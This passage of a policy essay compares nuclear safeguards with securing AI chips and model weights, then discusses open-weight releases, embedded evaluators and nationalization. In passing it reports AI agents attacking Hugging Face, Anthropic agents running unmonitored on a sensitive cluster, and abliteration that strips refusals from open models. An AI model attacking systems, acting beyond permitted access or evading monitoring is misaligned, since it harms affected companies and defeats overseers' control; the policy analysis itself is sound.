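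Inspectors also need to detect a loss quickly enough. The IAEA estimates that a state with a bomb factory ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into bomb parts, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20% enrichment. Under an IAEA rule quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, detection times should roughly match these conversion times, so inspectors have to check metal far more often than fresh reactor fuel. Breakout time is based on the same reasoning.

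Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state declares. In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements led the IAEA to look for hidden sites as well. Its Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and access. But, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, signing it is voluntary, so the states that cause the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections.

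### Keeping thieves out

To protect a nuclear site, a government usually starts with a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers the site must be able to stop. It covers their numbers, their weapons and any help they might have from inside. The site's operator then chooses guards, fences, locks and alarms to match.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, sets common obligations for states. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the Convention's 2005 Amendment extended these obligations to cover sabotage and material in domestic use, storage and transport. The Amendment also aimed to help states work together to find and recover stolen material.

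Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, called the Amendment "the single most important step" towards stronger nuclear security. It took effect in May 2016, after two-thirds of the convention's parties had joined. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) quotes Amano as saying that this had taken nearly 11 years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties.

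### The thefts of the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states had huge stocks of nuclear material and little money to guard them. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists ten significant cases of trafficking from 1992 to 1995. In the first, an employee of a research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium over five months. Most of the other thieves also worked at the site they stole from, acted alone and were desperate for money. They had little idea how to find a buyer, and in most cases the buyer was an undercover agent.

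Police caught the Podolsk thief at a railway station while investigating something else. Only one of the ten cases in the table, a theft of fuel rods from a naval base at Andreyeva Guba, shows signs that anyone noticed the loss at the site. The others came to light through stings, tip-offs and luck. According to a Russian account published by PBS, thieves could get around the accounting system because of gaps such as the use of the kilogram as the unit of measure. The Podolsk employee took about 300 grams a month on average.

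Even poor records could eventually reveal a theft. Between 1992 and 1997, about 2 kg of uranium enriched to 90% disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia that was at war. When Russian inspectors regained access, they compared what they found with the 1992 inventory and knew at once that the uranium was gone. They couldn't tell who had taken it or when, and nobody had found it by 2002.

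Apart from an 18.5 kg theft that Russian security officers stopped in 1998, the HEU in Potter and Sokova's table contained about 11 kg of uranium-235 in total, less than half a significant quantity. This small total is reassuring only if the known cases are typical. Potter and Sokova think the true number of cases is probably much larger, and competent thieves are less likely to be caught. Governments also hide and distort the record. Russian officials have given totals ranging from no thefts of weapons-usable material to 52 thefts of nuclear material, and Georgia never officially reported the Sukhumi loss to the IAEA.

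### What US help achieved

The United States spent more than $1 billion over two decades on security at Russian nuclear sites, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. American specialists helped install fences, cameras, metal doors, seals and computerised inventories, and trained Russian staff to maintain them. US teams rated 25 sites on their ability to keep the systems working. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, the number of high ratings rose by about half and that of low ratings fell by about half.

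Insider theft was the weak point in US efforts to help Russia secure its nuclear material. A 2007 GAO audit found that the US Energy Department had counted buildings as "secured" after quick upgrades that left out most of the measures against theft by staff, even though the department regarded insider theft as one of its most pressing concerns. Russia ended most of the cooperation in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine. At one site, the Americans never learned whether several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors had been finished. In 2020, independent experts still considered insiders the greatest threat to Russia's material.

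Nobody can say how many thefts the programme prevented. Potter and Sokova found no confirmed cases from mid-1995 to 1998, except possibly the one at Sukhumi. Some analysts credited better security, while others suspected that smugglers had become harder to catch.

The IAEA's incident database has the same limitation. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and 359 of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material, and many of the rest involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine. The last seizure of kilograms of weapons-usable material was in 1994, according to Physics Today, but Potter and Sokova list a June 1995 seizure in Moscow of 1.7 kg that was stolen in 1994.

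The number of incidents reported to the IAEA depends heavily on which states report. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives 236 incidents for 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents. The other 111 may have had none, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them.

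### Chips can be counted, copies can't

| | Plutonium and HEU | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count the stock? | Yes, with small measurement errors | Yes, one by one | No, because a copy can be anywhere |
| Does a theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What does use do? | Reactors consume it and bombs destroy it | Chips wear out | Nothing, and one copy can produce more |
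| Can a detector find it? | Often, by its radiation | Not by radiation, but a chip could report its location | No |
| How long does it stay dangerous? | Thousands of years or more | Until newer chips make it obsolete | Until similar models are widely available |

The most important difference is that stealing nuclear material leaves a gap in the inventory, while copying model weights does not. If someone had copied a model from the Sukhumi institute instead of taking its uranium, the original would still have been on the servers, and an inventory in 1997 would have matched the one from 1992. A company can log every access to its weights, but a log works more like a seal on a container than like a set of accounts. An intruder who gets around the log leaves nothing for a later inventory to find.

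The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once a reactor has consumed it or someone has diluted it beyond recovery. Model weights are not used up when someone runs them, and a thief can give copies to ten allies and still keep one. A state that helps another recover stolen uranium removes the danger, but recovering one copy of stolen weights doesn't, because other copies may remain.

Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they go out of date. The missing Sukhumi uranium would still work in a bomb today, but a company has to protect a model only while its abilities are rare.

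Chips are much closer to fissile material than model weights are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both chips and fissile material have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder. An inspector can count them exactly, provided they are genuine, whereas a 1% measurement error at a data centre with 100,000 chips would hide 1,000 of them. Chip smuggling is harder to stop, though. The same paper points out that chips give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up.

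Confidential computing could make weights a little more like a physical material. If only certain chips could decrypt a model, a thief with the encrypted file would have to steal some of those chips too, and inspectors can count chips. But today's chips aren't secure enough to stop a state, and encryption doesn't protect against copies that someone took earlier.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

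Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known version of the comparison. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences that name each recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would inspect data centres in person, watch them through tamper-evident cameras and verify that owners had scrapped obsolete chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also think chips have an advantage over uranium, because a manufacturer can program a chip to check its location and shut itself down if someone moves it.

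One argument for the comparison with nuclear material is that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. The evidence is a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its benchmark scores. This supports controls on training, but it is weak evidence about theft, because a thief gets the model without having to train it.

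Hendrycks and colleagues liken weights to secret information about weapons of mass destruction rather than to uranium. This is a better match because a spy can copy a bomb design too. But a bomb design is of little use without uranium that almost nobody can buy, while the chips for a small hacking campaign were on open sale in 2025 for about $3 million. Secret weights and controlled chips therefore back each other up less well than secret designs and controlled uranium do.

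Their controls on chips and weights mainly target terrorists and small hostile states, while they rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. This makes the nuclear precedent more relevant, because it is easier to keep chips from a group that can't afford a large cluster than from China.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Supporters of an international AI agency also tend to focus on chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker, who argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become as manageable as it is for nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrate on hardware and researchers prepare the methods in time. The paper also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute but concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls.

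*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three main criticisms of the comparison between AI and nuclear regulation. The first is that governments don't agree on the risks of frontier AI. The paper replies that independent tests of models can provide evidence of risk. The second is that the IAEA has failed. The paper replies that most assessments credit the agency with building agreement on safeguards and catching violations, and that 178 of the 193 UN members have joined it. The third is that AI is intangible software. The proposed AI agency would monitor companies and physical facilities such as computing clusters, which can be inspected. This answers the objection for large training runs, but not for a stolen copy of model weights in an undeclared building.

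*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more sceptical. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and detect traces of fissile material. Tests of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that the model lacks one. An AI agency that couldn't solve this problem would resemble the IAEA but lack the evidence that makes it work. This objection applies strongly to an agency that certifies models as safe, but much less to one that counts chips.

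The same paper uses Iran to show that even good evidence has limits. Inspectors found violations, but the consequences took decades because governments on the UN Security Council had to decide on them. An AI agency could face a longer delay over stolen weights, since it would first have to convince those governments that a theft had happened.

### What AI security could borrow

Nuclear security's shared definition of the attacker would transfer well to frontier AI. RAND's attacker classes already give companies common terms, but each company decides which class to prepare for, and reviewers then argue about whether it has succeeded. If governments set a design basis threat for frontier weights, companies and inspectors would work to the same standard. That threat would have to include intelligence services, which are much stronger than the attackers in the nuclear record, such as underpaid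 employees looking for a buyer.

The thefts of the 1990s are also a reason to deal with insiders early. AI companies can adopt the vetting and two-person rules used at nuclear sites, though insiders' motives differ. Staff at a frontier AI company are well paid, so a spy is less likely to find one who is desperate for money, but a foreign government can still threaten relatives or appeal to loyalty. A company could easily repeat the Energy Department's mistake by calling its weights secure once it has defences against outsiders and leaving measures against its own staff until later.

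A stricter company could also ask outsiders to check its work. When a state asks, the IAEA sends foreign specialists to review how the state protects its nuclear sites. AI companies could review one another in the same way, but a reviewer who learns how a rival's network works might be able to exploit its weak points remotely, which a nuclear reviewer can't do with the weak points of a fence. Companies would therefore probably prefer a neutral team with no AI business of its own.

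Transport deserves particular care. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993 happened during authorised transport, and that in more than 59% of those cases nobody has recovered the material. The SL5 draft would have companies carry drives with model data between isolated sites. Unlike uranium, the data can be encrypted, which protects it even if someone steals a drive, as long as the key doesn't travel with the drive.

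Help for weaker partners may be the most useful precedent. The United States paid for fences in Russia because a theft there would also have endangered Americans. A country that depends on another's security under an AI treaty has the same reason to help. According to GAO, though, Russia kept the programme out of major facilities in three closed cities that produced weapons material, and the rest of the cooperation collapsed when relations broke down. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to let a rival near their best models. Help with ordinary defences, such as staff vetting or secure hardware, is easier to accept, and each side should be able to run those defences alone if the agreement ends.

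AI developers could also benefit from a confidential register of thefts and near misses, like the one the IAEA keeps for nuclear material. The IAEA relies on states to report incidents voluntarily, and many don't. Companies worried about their share price would be no more willing, so reporting to an AI register would probably have to be a legal duty.

Governments also took decades to extend nuclear safeguards. The first IAEA safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research and small power reactors. An AI regime could start just as modestly, but governments would have about two years to tighten it if companies come close to automating AI research by 2028.

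## Does strong security shut out open models and outside scrutiny?

Hundreds of companies want some model weights to be freely available. They publish models or build products on models that others have published, and they fear that governments will treat every model as something to lock up. Other critics worry that a developer could use security as an excuse to hide its conduct from the public. These problems need separate answers, because a company can publish its weights and reveal little about how it made them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. A company could also publish its research and keep its weights secret.

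### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Within days there were reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and Microsoft listed more than 270 by 3 August.

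The signatories make three main arguments:

- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find flaws and respond to attacks.
- **Transparency.** Many researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards, whereas closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
- **Competition.** Customers can switch suppliers and keep control of their data, and the economy depends less on a few providers.

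The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban and set no limit on how capable an open-weight model may be. Many of them sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open models. OpenAI and Google keep their own best models closed, so their signatures don't mean they want frontier weights to be public.

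The best evidence for the defence argument comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July, its staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to commercial providers' frontier models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on the company's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and none of the credentials in the log left the company.

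Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, signed the letter but wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could fix part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But a company under attack may not have time for vetting and may not want to send stolen passwords to another firm. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, but one was good enough for this job. Defenders in this position would lose little if developers guarded only their newest models.

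### Release by level of risk

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent company that refused to sign the letter. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, denying that the company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models and calling the harmless ones a public good. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. A ban also wouldn't address his greatest fear, that China will train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

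Amodei accepts much of what the signatories wrote about competition, but he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, which would assess whether openness adds to the risk. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from limits on open ones, but a test that applies equally to both is harder to dismiss as protectionism.

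Anyone testing an open model would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. One method, called abliteration, stops a model from refusing requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". That number doesn't measure how capable the models are or what people do with them, but it suggests that a tester would learn little from an open model's refusals and should measure what the model can do without them.

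*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. The paper argues against treating all open-weight models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. It also argues that licence terms are probably no substitute for deciding whether to release a model, since the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. Because developers have no common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

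Any system of tiers will misclassify some models, because tests can miss an ability. A developer can later publish a model it wrongly kept closed, but it can't take back one it wrongly published. That is a reason to hold back the most capable models for some months before opening them. The delay would also give defenders time to fix the software flaws those models can find.

Strong security is compatible with outside scrutiny and with open models, except models that are too dangerous to publish. A single open release of such a model would defeat any plan that depends on limiting its capabilities to known parties. RAND's framework excludes models whose weights need no protection, so it doesn't require a company to secure the weights of a small translation model.

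### Why auditors are also a security risk

Outsiders who want to judge a developer's conduct need to see more than its finished models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a model just before its release couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from the way a company uses a model internally, or from gaps in its monitoring. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it tests AI models and was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. But the incidents Anthropic disclosed in August support the conclusion, since many happened on the company's own systems.

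But evaluators with that kind of access pose the same problem as treaty inspectors, because each is another insider a spy could bribe, threaten or hack. They may also work for several rival companies. For this reason, Anthropic does not routinely show them its models' architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

The added risk from outside evaluators may be small next to the risk from a company's own staff. Suppose 50 employees have sensitive access and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9%. Adding six equally reliable evaluators would raise it to 5.4%, or to about 10% if each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that careful vetting matters more than keeping the number of evaluators very low.

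Most evaluators also don't need a copy of the weights. They need to run the model, read training code and logs, and talk to staff, all of which a company can allow without releasing the weights. Interpretability researchers do need access to the weights, but they could work inside the same isolated systems as the company's own researchers. Outside scrutiny therefore mainly threatens the secrecy of a company's methods.

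Confidentiality can also make outside scrutiny harder. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR describes how the organisation prepared a report on the risk that developers lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. For months, until the companies had decided what to redact, only a handful of people at METR could discuss the material. When more colleagues saw it, they raised many points that the small group had missed.

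### Publishing the research and locking up the weights

Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Plan A would make this a rule, which it calls total research transparency and compares with two stricter regimes.

Under total research transparency, companies would train models in research data centres with two internal databases. One would hold the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive numbers, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look at it directly. The other would hold the code, the prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, or pay to run experiments in the data centre with the same access as a company researcher. Customers would use the finished models in separate data centres that run only approved models and send out only their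 answers.

Everything leaving a research data centre would go through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for space on it, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they sent. The limit alone is a weak defence, because two terabytes of weights would get through in 23 days. As with any cap on outgoing data, delaying theft for longer depends on spotting weights hidden in ordinary traffic. The public copy would help inspectors spot them, but an accomplice could also download the weights from it.

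Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers would be inside a guarded site. Auditors from both countries could see everything there and would publish reports with sensitive details removed. Researchers could go home, and the authors expect most leaks to come from what they remember. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live at the site for long periods and send out little more than an occasional yes or no, so governments and the public would have to trust the auditors' judgement.

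One Plan A author estimated how much AI progress would reach covert projects under each regime, and how much safety-relevant information would reach governments and the public. The leak figures extend his 38% estimate for Plan A, with the same even split between methods and the training compute that ends up in the weights:

total progress leaked = 0.5 × share of methods and data leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked

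| Regime | Methods and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | Almost none |

All the inputs are judgements. The team calls its figures for methods very rough, says its members aren't security experts, and invites experts to make their own forecasts. The estimate also depends on the even split between methods and compute. If methods and data account for 70% of progress, the leak under total research transparency rises to about 50%.

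The estimates also depend on weight security. If thieves could take all of the weights, about 57% of progress would leak even with algorithmic security, far more than under total research transparency with well-guarded weights. A company would therefore gain much less from keeping its research secret if it hadn't secured its weights first.

Moving from total research transparency to filtered transparency would keep 14 points of progress from leaking, but it would also withhold 50 points of safety-relevant information. Plan A argues that this isn't worthwhile, because bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. At present, officials who want to know whether a new training method is dangerous have to rely on employees of the company that uses it, who have a conflict of interest. If the company published its research, universities and rival developers could check the method too.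 Publication would also make it harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

It might also weaken the race between companies. Many AI researchers think models are safer while they reason in readable text, because people can monitor the reasoning. Each company has a reason to explore designs that give up readable reasoning, since a rival might do so first. If every company could copy a new design immediately, none would gain much by moving first.

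The paper also lists drawbacks. Companies would have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, so the plan would subsidise it or perhaps offer temporary patents on safety techniques. Companies might also avoid research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. Leading developers and much of the US government would probably oppose a rule that gives their methods to rivals.

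Plan A can tolerate leaked methods because both governments limit how fast companies improve their models and inspectors search for hidden chips. A company that relies on its lead has neither protection, and its rivals could immediately use any methods it published. The METR evaluator favours total research transparency but expects governments to accept less, because full transparency would expose companies' valuable secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

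### Embedded evaluators

A less radical approach is to let a few outsiders into the company. On 12 September, Amodei promised to do this as the first step in his plan to slow AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

In October, Anthropic did much of what it had promised. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed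 too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator at the top. Organisations at the bottom level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make everything public because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

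OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR and Apollo, along with two other AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to and can withhold information for reasons that include security and intellectual property.
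- Transluce has a six-week pilot to study OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will do less than it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.
- Goodfire will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI's partners have not defined further.

These details come largely from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Other observers agree that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms don't amount to employee-level access, though he thought they plausibly satisfied the weaker White House accord. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety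 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

One of Apollo's conditions could discourage whistleblowers. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who suspected a colleague of copying weights might well keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

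Security probably doesn't explain most of the difference in access between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both reportedly have defences at or just below SL3, yet Anthropic gave METR much broader access. OpenAI might still have good reasons for caution that outsiders can't see. A government or an independent panel could test those reasons by deciding disputes over what a company withholds, so that the company isn't the only judge of its own security risks. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), computer security researchers took decades to develop their own norms for weighing transparency against its side effects, and those norms are still imperfect.

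Even generous access won't help much if too few people use it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had already run into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

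Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators check specific claims, which could save them effort and show them fewer secrets. If a company claimed to monitor all its internal AI agents, for example, the evaluators would choose clusters themselves and look for unmonitored agents. Such a check might have found the sensitive cluster where Anthropic's agents worked without monitoring, and the evaluators wouldn't have needed to learn how the company trains its models. But evaluators would look only where a company had made a claim, the limitation the METR evaluator described.

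Nobody has clearly agreed to check that outsiders can't steal the weights, which is the claim that matters most for this kind of security. OpenAI describes the work of its four assessors as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It would have to trust an evaluator who tested its defences against theft much more than one who studied the model's behaviour, because the findings would also help a spy.

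## Does strong security entrench companies or lead to nationalization?

Protecting a model from theft by a state is expensive, and a company that spends $50 billion a year can afford it far more easily than one that spends $1 billion. If governments required this protection, they might leave frontier AI to the few companies that already lead. If those companies still couldn't stop foreign spies, a government might step in to help and end up running AI development itself.

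### Why security favours large companies

Much of the cost of security is fixed. A shielded building or a team that watches the network around the clock costs about the same whether a company trains one model or ten. Other costs, such as vetting staff and guarding data centres, grow with the company. The share of a developer's budget that goes to security is

share = F ÷ B + v

where F is the fixed cost per year, B is the annual budget, and v is the share of the budget that covers the costs that grow with the company. Suppose that F is $1 billion and v is 5%. The last column shows what happens if five developers share the fixed cost equally.

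| Annual budget | Security alone | Fixed cost shared by five developers |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 7% | 5.4% |
| $5 billion | 25% | 9% |
| $1 billion | 105% | 25% |

These numbers are illustrative, because no AI company has published what it would cost to defend against a state. newmoney's Greek summary of a December *Financial Times* report on OpenAI and Anthropic mentions significant economic and operating costs and slower model development, but gives no figures. The two existing guesses differ on whether security costs would favour large companies. Nevo's guess of tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres would be a huge fixed cost, which would favour them. Ladish's guess is a third of a company's budget, and if every company paid that share, security would not favour the large ones. A small company may even have less to protect, since it has fewer buildings, fewer staff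 with access and less code.

But small companies usually pay more to borrow. Some bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave yield almost 18%, according to Horowitz's opinion column on borrowing for new data centres, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. At that rate, a company that borrowed $1 billion for a secure building would pay almost $180 million a year in interest.

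The cost of chips already keeps most companies from developing frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so a $1 billion secure building would raise the cost by about a third. That could stop a company that can barely afford the chips, but it wouldn't affect the thousands of companies that already can't afford them.

### Rules that remove cheap competition

Security rules can also protect the leading companies from rivals that don't try to match their models. Smaller developers save money by distilling stronger models, and many businesses use open-weight models instead of paying for a closed one. A strict ban on either would leave customers with fewer suppliers and probably higher prices.

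The companies that would gain also decide which customers look like distillers. They have a legitimate reason to stop a foreign rival from copying their models, but also a commercial reason to treat a university or start-up the same way. A narrower rule could punish customers who hide their identity or evade an account ban, without forbidding all training on a model's answers.

Chinese commentators make a similar accusation about security warnings. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that companies should prefer Western models for cybersecurity work. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who said that safety depends on how a customer deploys a model and who can access its data, and that Friar's remarks reflect pressure from competitive Chinese models.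 The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in the sales of Chinese models. Still, the expert is right that a business can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to China. Friar's warning was about the safety of customers, so it is not evidence about whether OpenAI needs to guard its own weights.

American defence work has a more formal barrier. A company can get permission to hold classified material on its premises only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors it. If access to secret threat briefings or secure data centres worked the same way, a new AI developer might need sponsorship from a company it hoped to compete with.

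### Can the rules spare smaller developers?

Governments could limit the strictest duties to the few models that a state would spend a great deal to steal. In its advice, RAND already considers whether similar abilities are available elsewhere. A duty based on that test would lapse once someone published an equally capable open-weight model. A developer that stayed several months behind the frontier might never have to meet it, and would face the full cost only if it caught up.

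The threshold would be hard to set, as bank regulation shows. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically face stricter federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, partly to spare smaller banks the cost. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. An AI developer just under the threshold could similarly turn out to have a model worth stealing. Tests of what models can do would probably identify such developers more often than a threshold based on company size.

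Sharing facilities would reduce the cost for the companies that have to comply, as in the table's last column. The developers would need to keep their secrets from one another inside the shared site, and its operator could favour some tenants. A site holding five models would also be a more attractive target than a site holding one.

Weak security concentrates power too. If a government secretly steals the best model, another powerful organisation has it and everyone else is no better off. The public gains access only if the thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA, and an intelligence agency has little reason to do that. Deliberate open releases are a better option for people who want AI to be widely available.

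### From security to a state project

The argument that security leads to nationalization starts with RAND's doubt that companies can stop the strongest states without government help. Foreign intelligence services seem to treat the companies as national targets. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

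A government that helped companies secure their models would share classified information, which only people with security clearances could read. It might then want a say in whom the companies hire and where they keep their models. If it also paid for the buildings, it could set conditions on their use. Eventually officials might decide that they were already responsible for the project and should control it.

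None of these steps makes the next one inevitable. Private companies have built American combat aircraft and nuclear submarines under government security rules for decades and remain owned by shareholders. The government can also control a company's products without owning the company. In June 2026, for example, a government order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models.

The idea of a state AI project reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, and he had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security. In it, he extrapolated from growth in compute and better methods to argue that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, after AI systems had largely taken over AI research. He expected shocking demonstrations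 or serious attacks to alarm the national security agencies and lead the president to consider proposals that had seemed outrageous, from locking down the laboratories to taking them over. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans at every cognitive task. The commission wanted the United States to win a race, so a state project could be justified by security and then designed mainly for speed.

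### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest case for a state project on security grounds. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

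Interviewees thought it was a real possibility that China would sabotage an American laboratory that was close to superintelligence. Chinese spies would first copy what they needed to reproduce the laboratory's work. China would then make the sabotage look like an accident and have its own companies finish the project. Most discussions of theft assume that the victim can keep working, but sabotage could take away the time a lead was meant to provide.

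Harris and Harris also argue that China may know more about American models than Washington does, because US intelligence agencies can't legally spy on American companies, while China's can. A former researcher told them that laboratories were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Another, formerly at OpenAI, guessed that the company understood the danger but expected only a mild punishment for weak security, whereas slowing down to improve it could mean losing the race. If he is right, companies will not fix the problem on their own, though a rule that applied to all of them might be enough.

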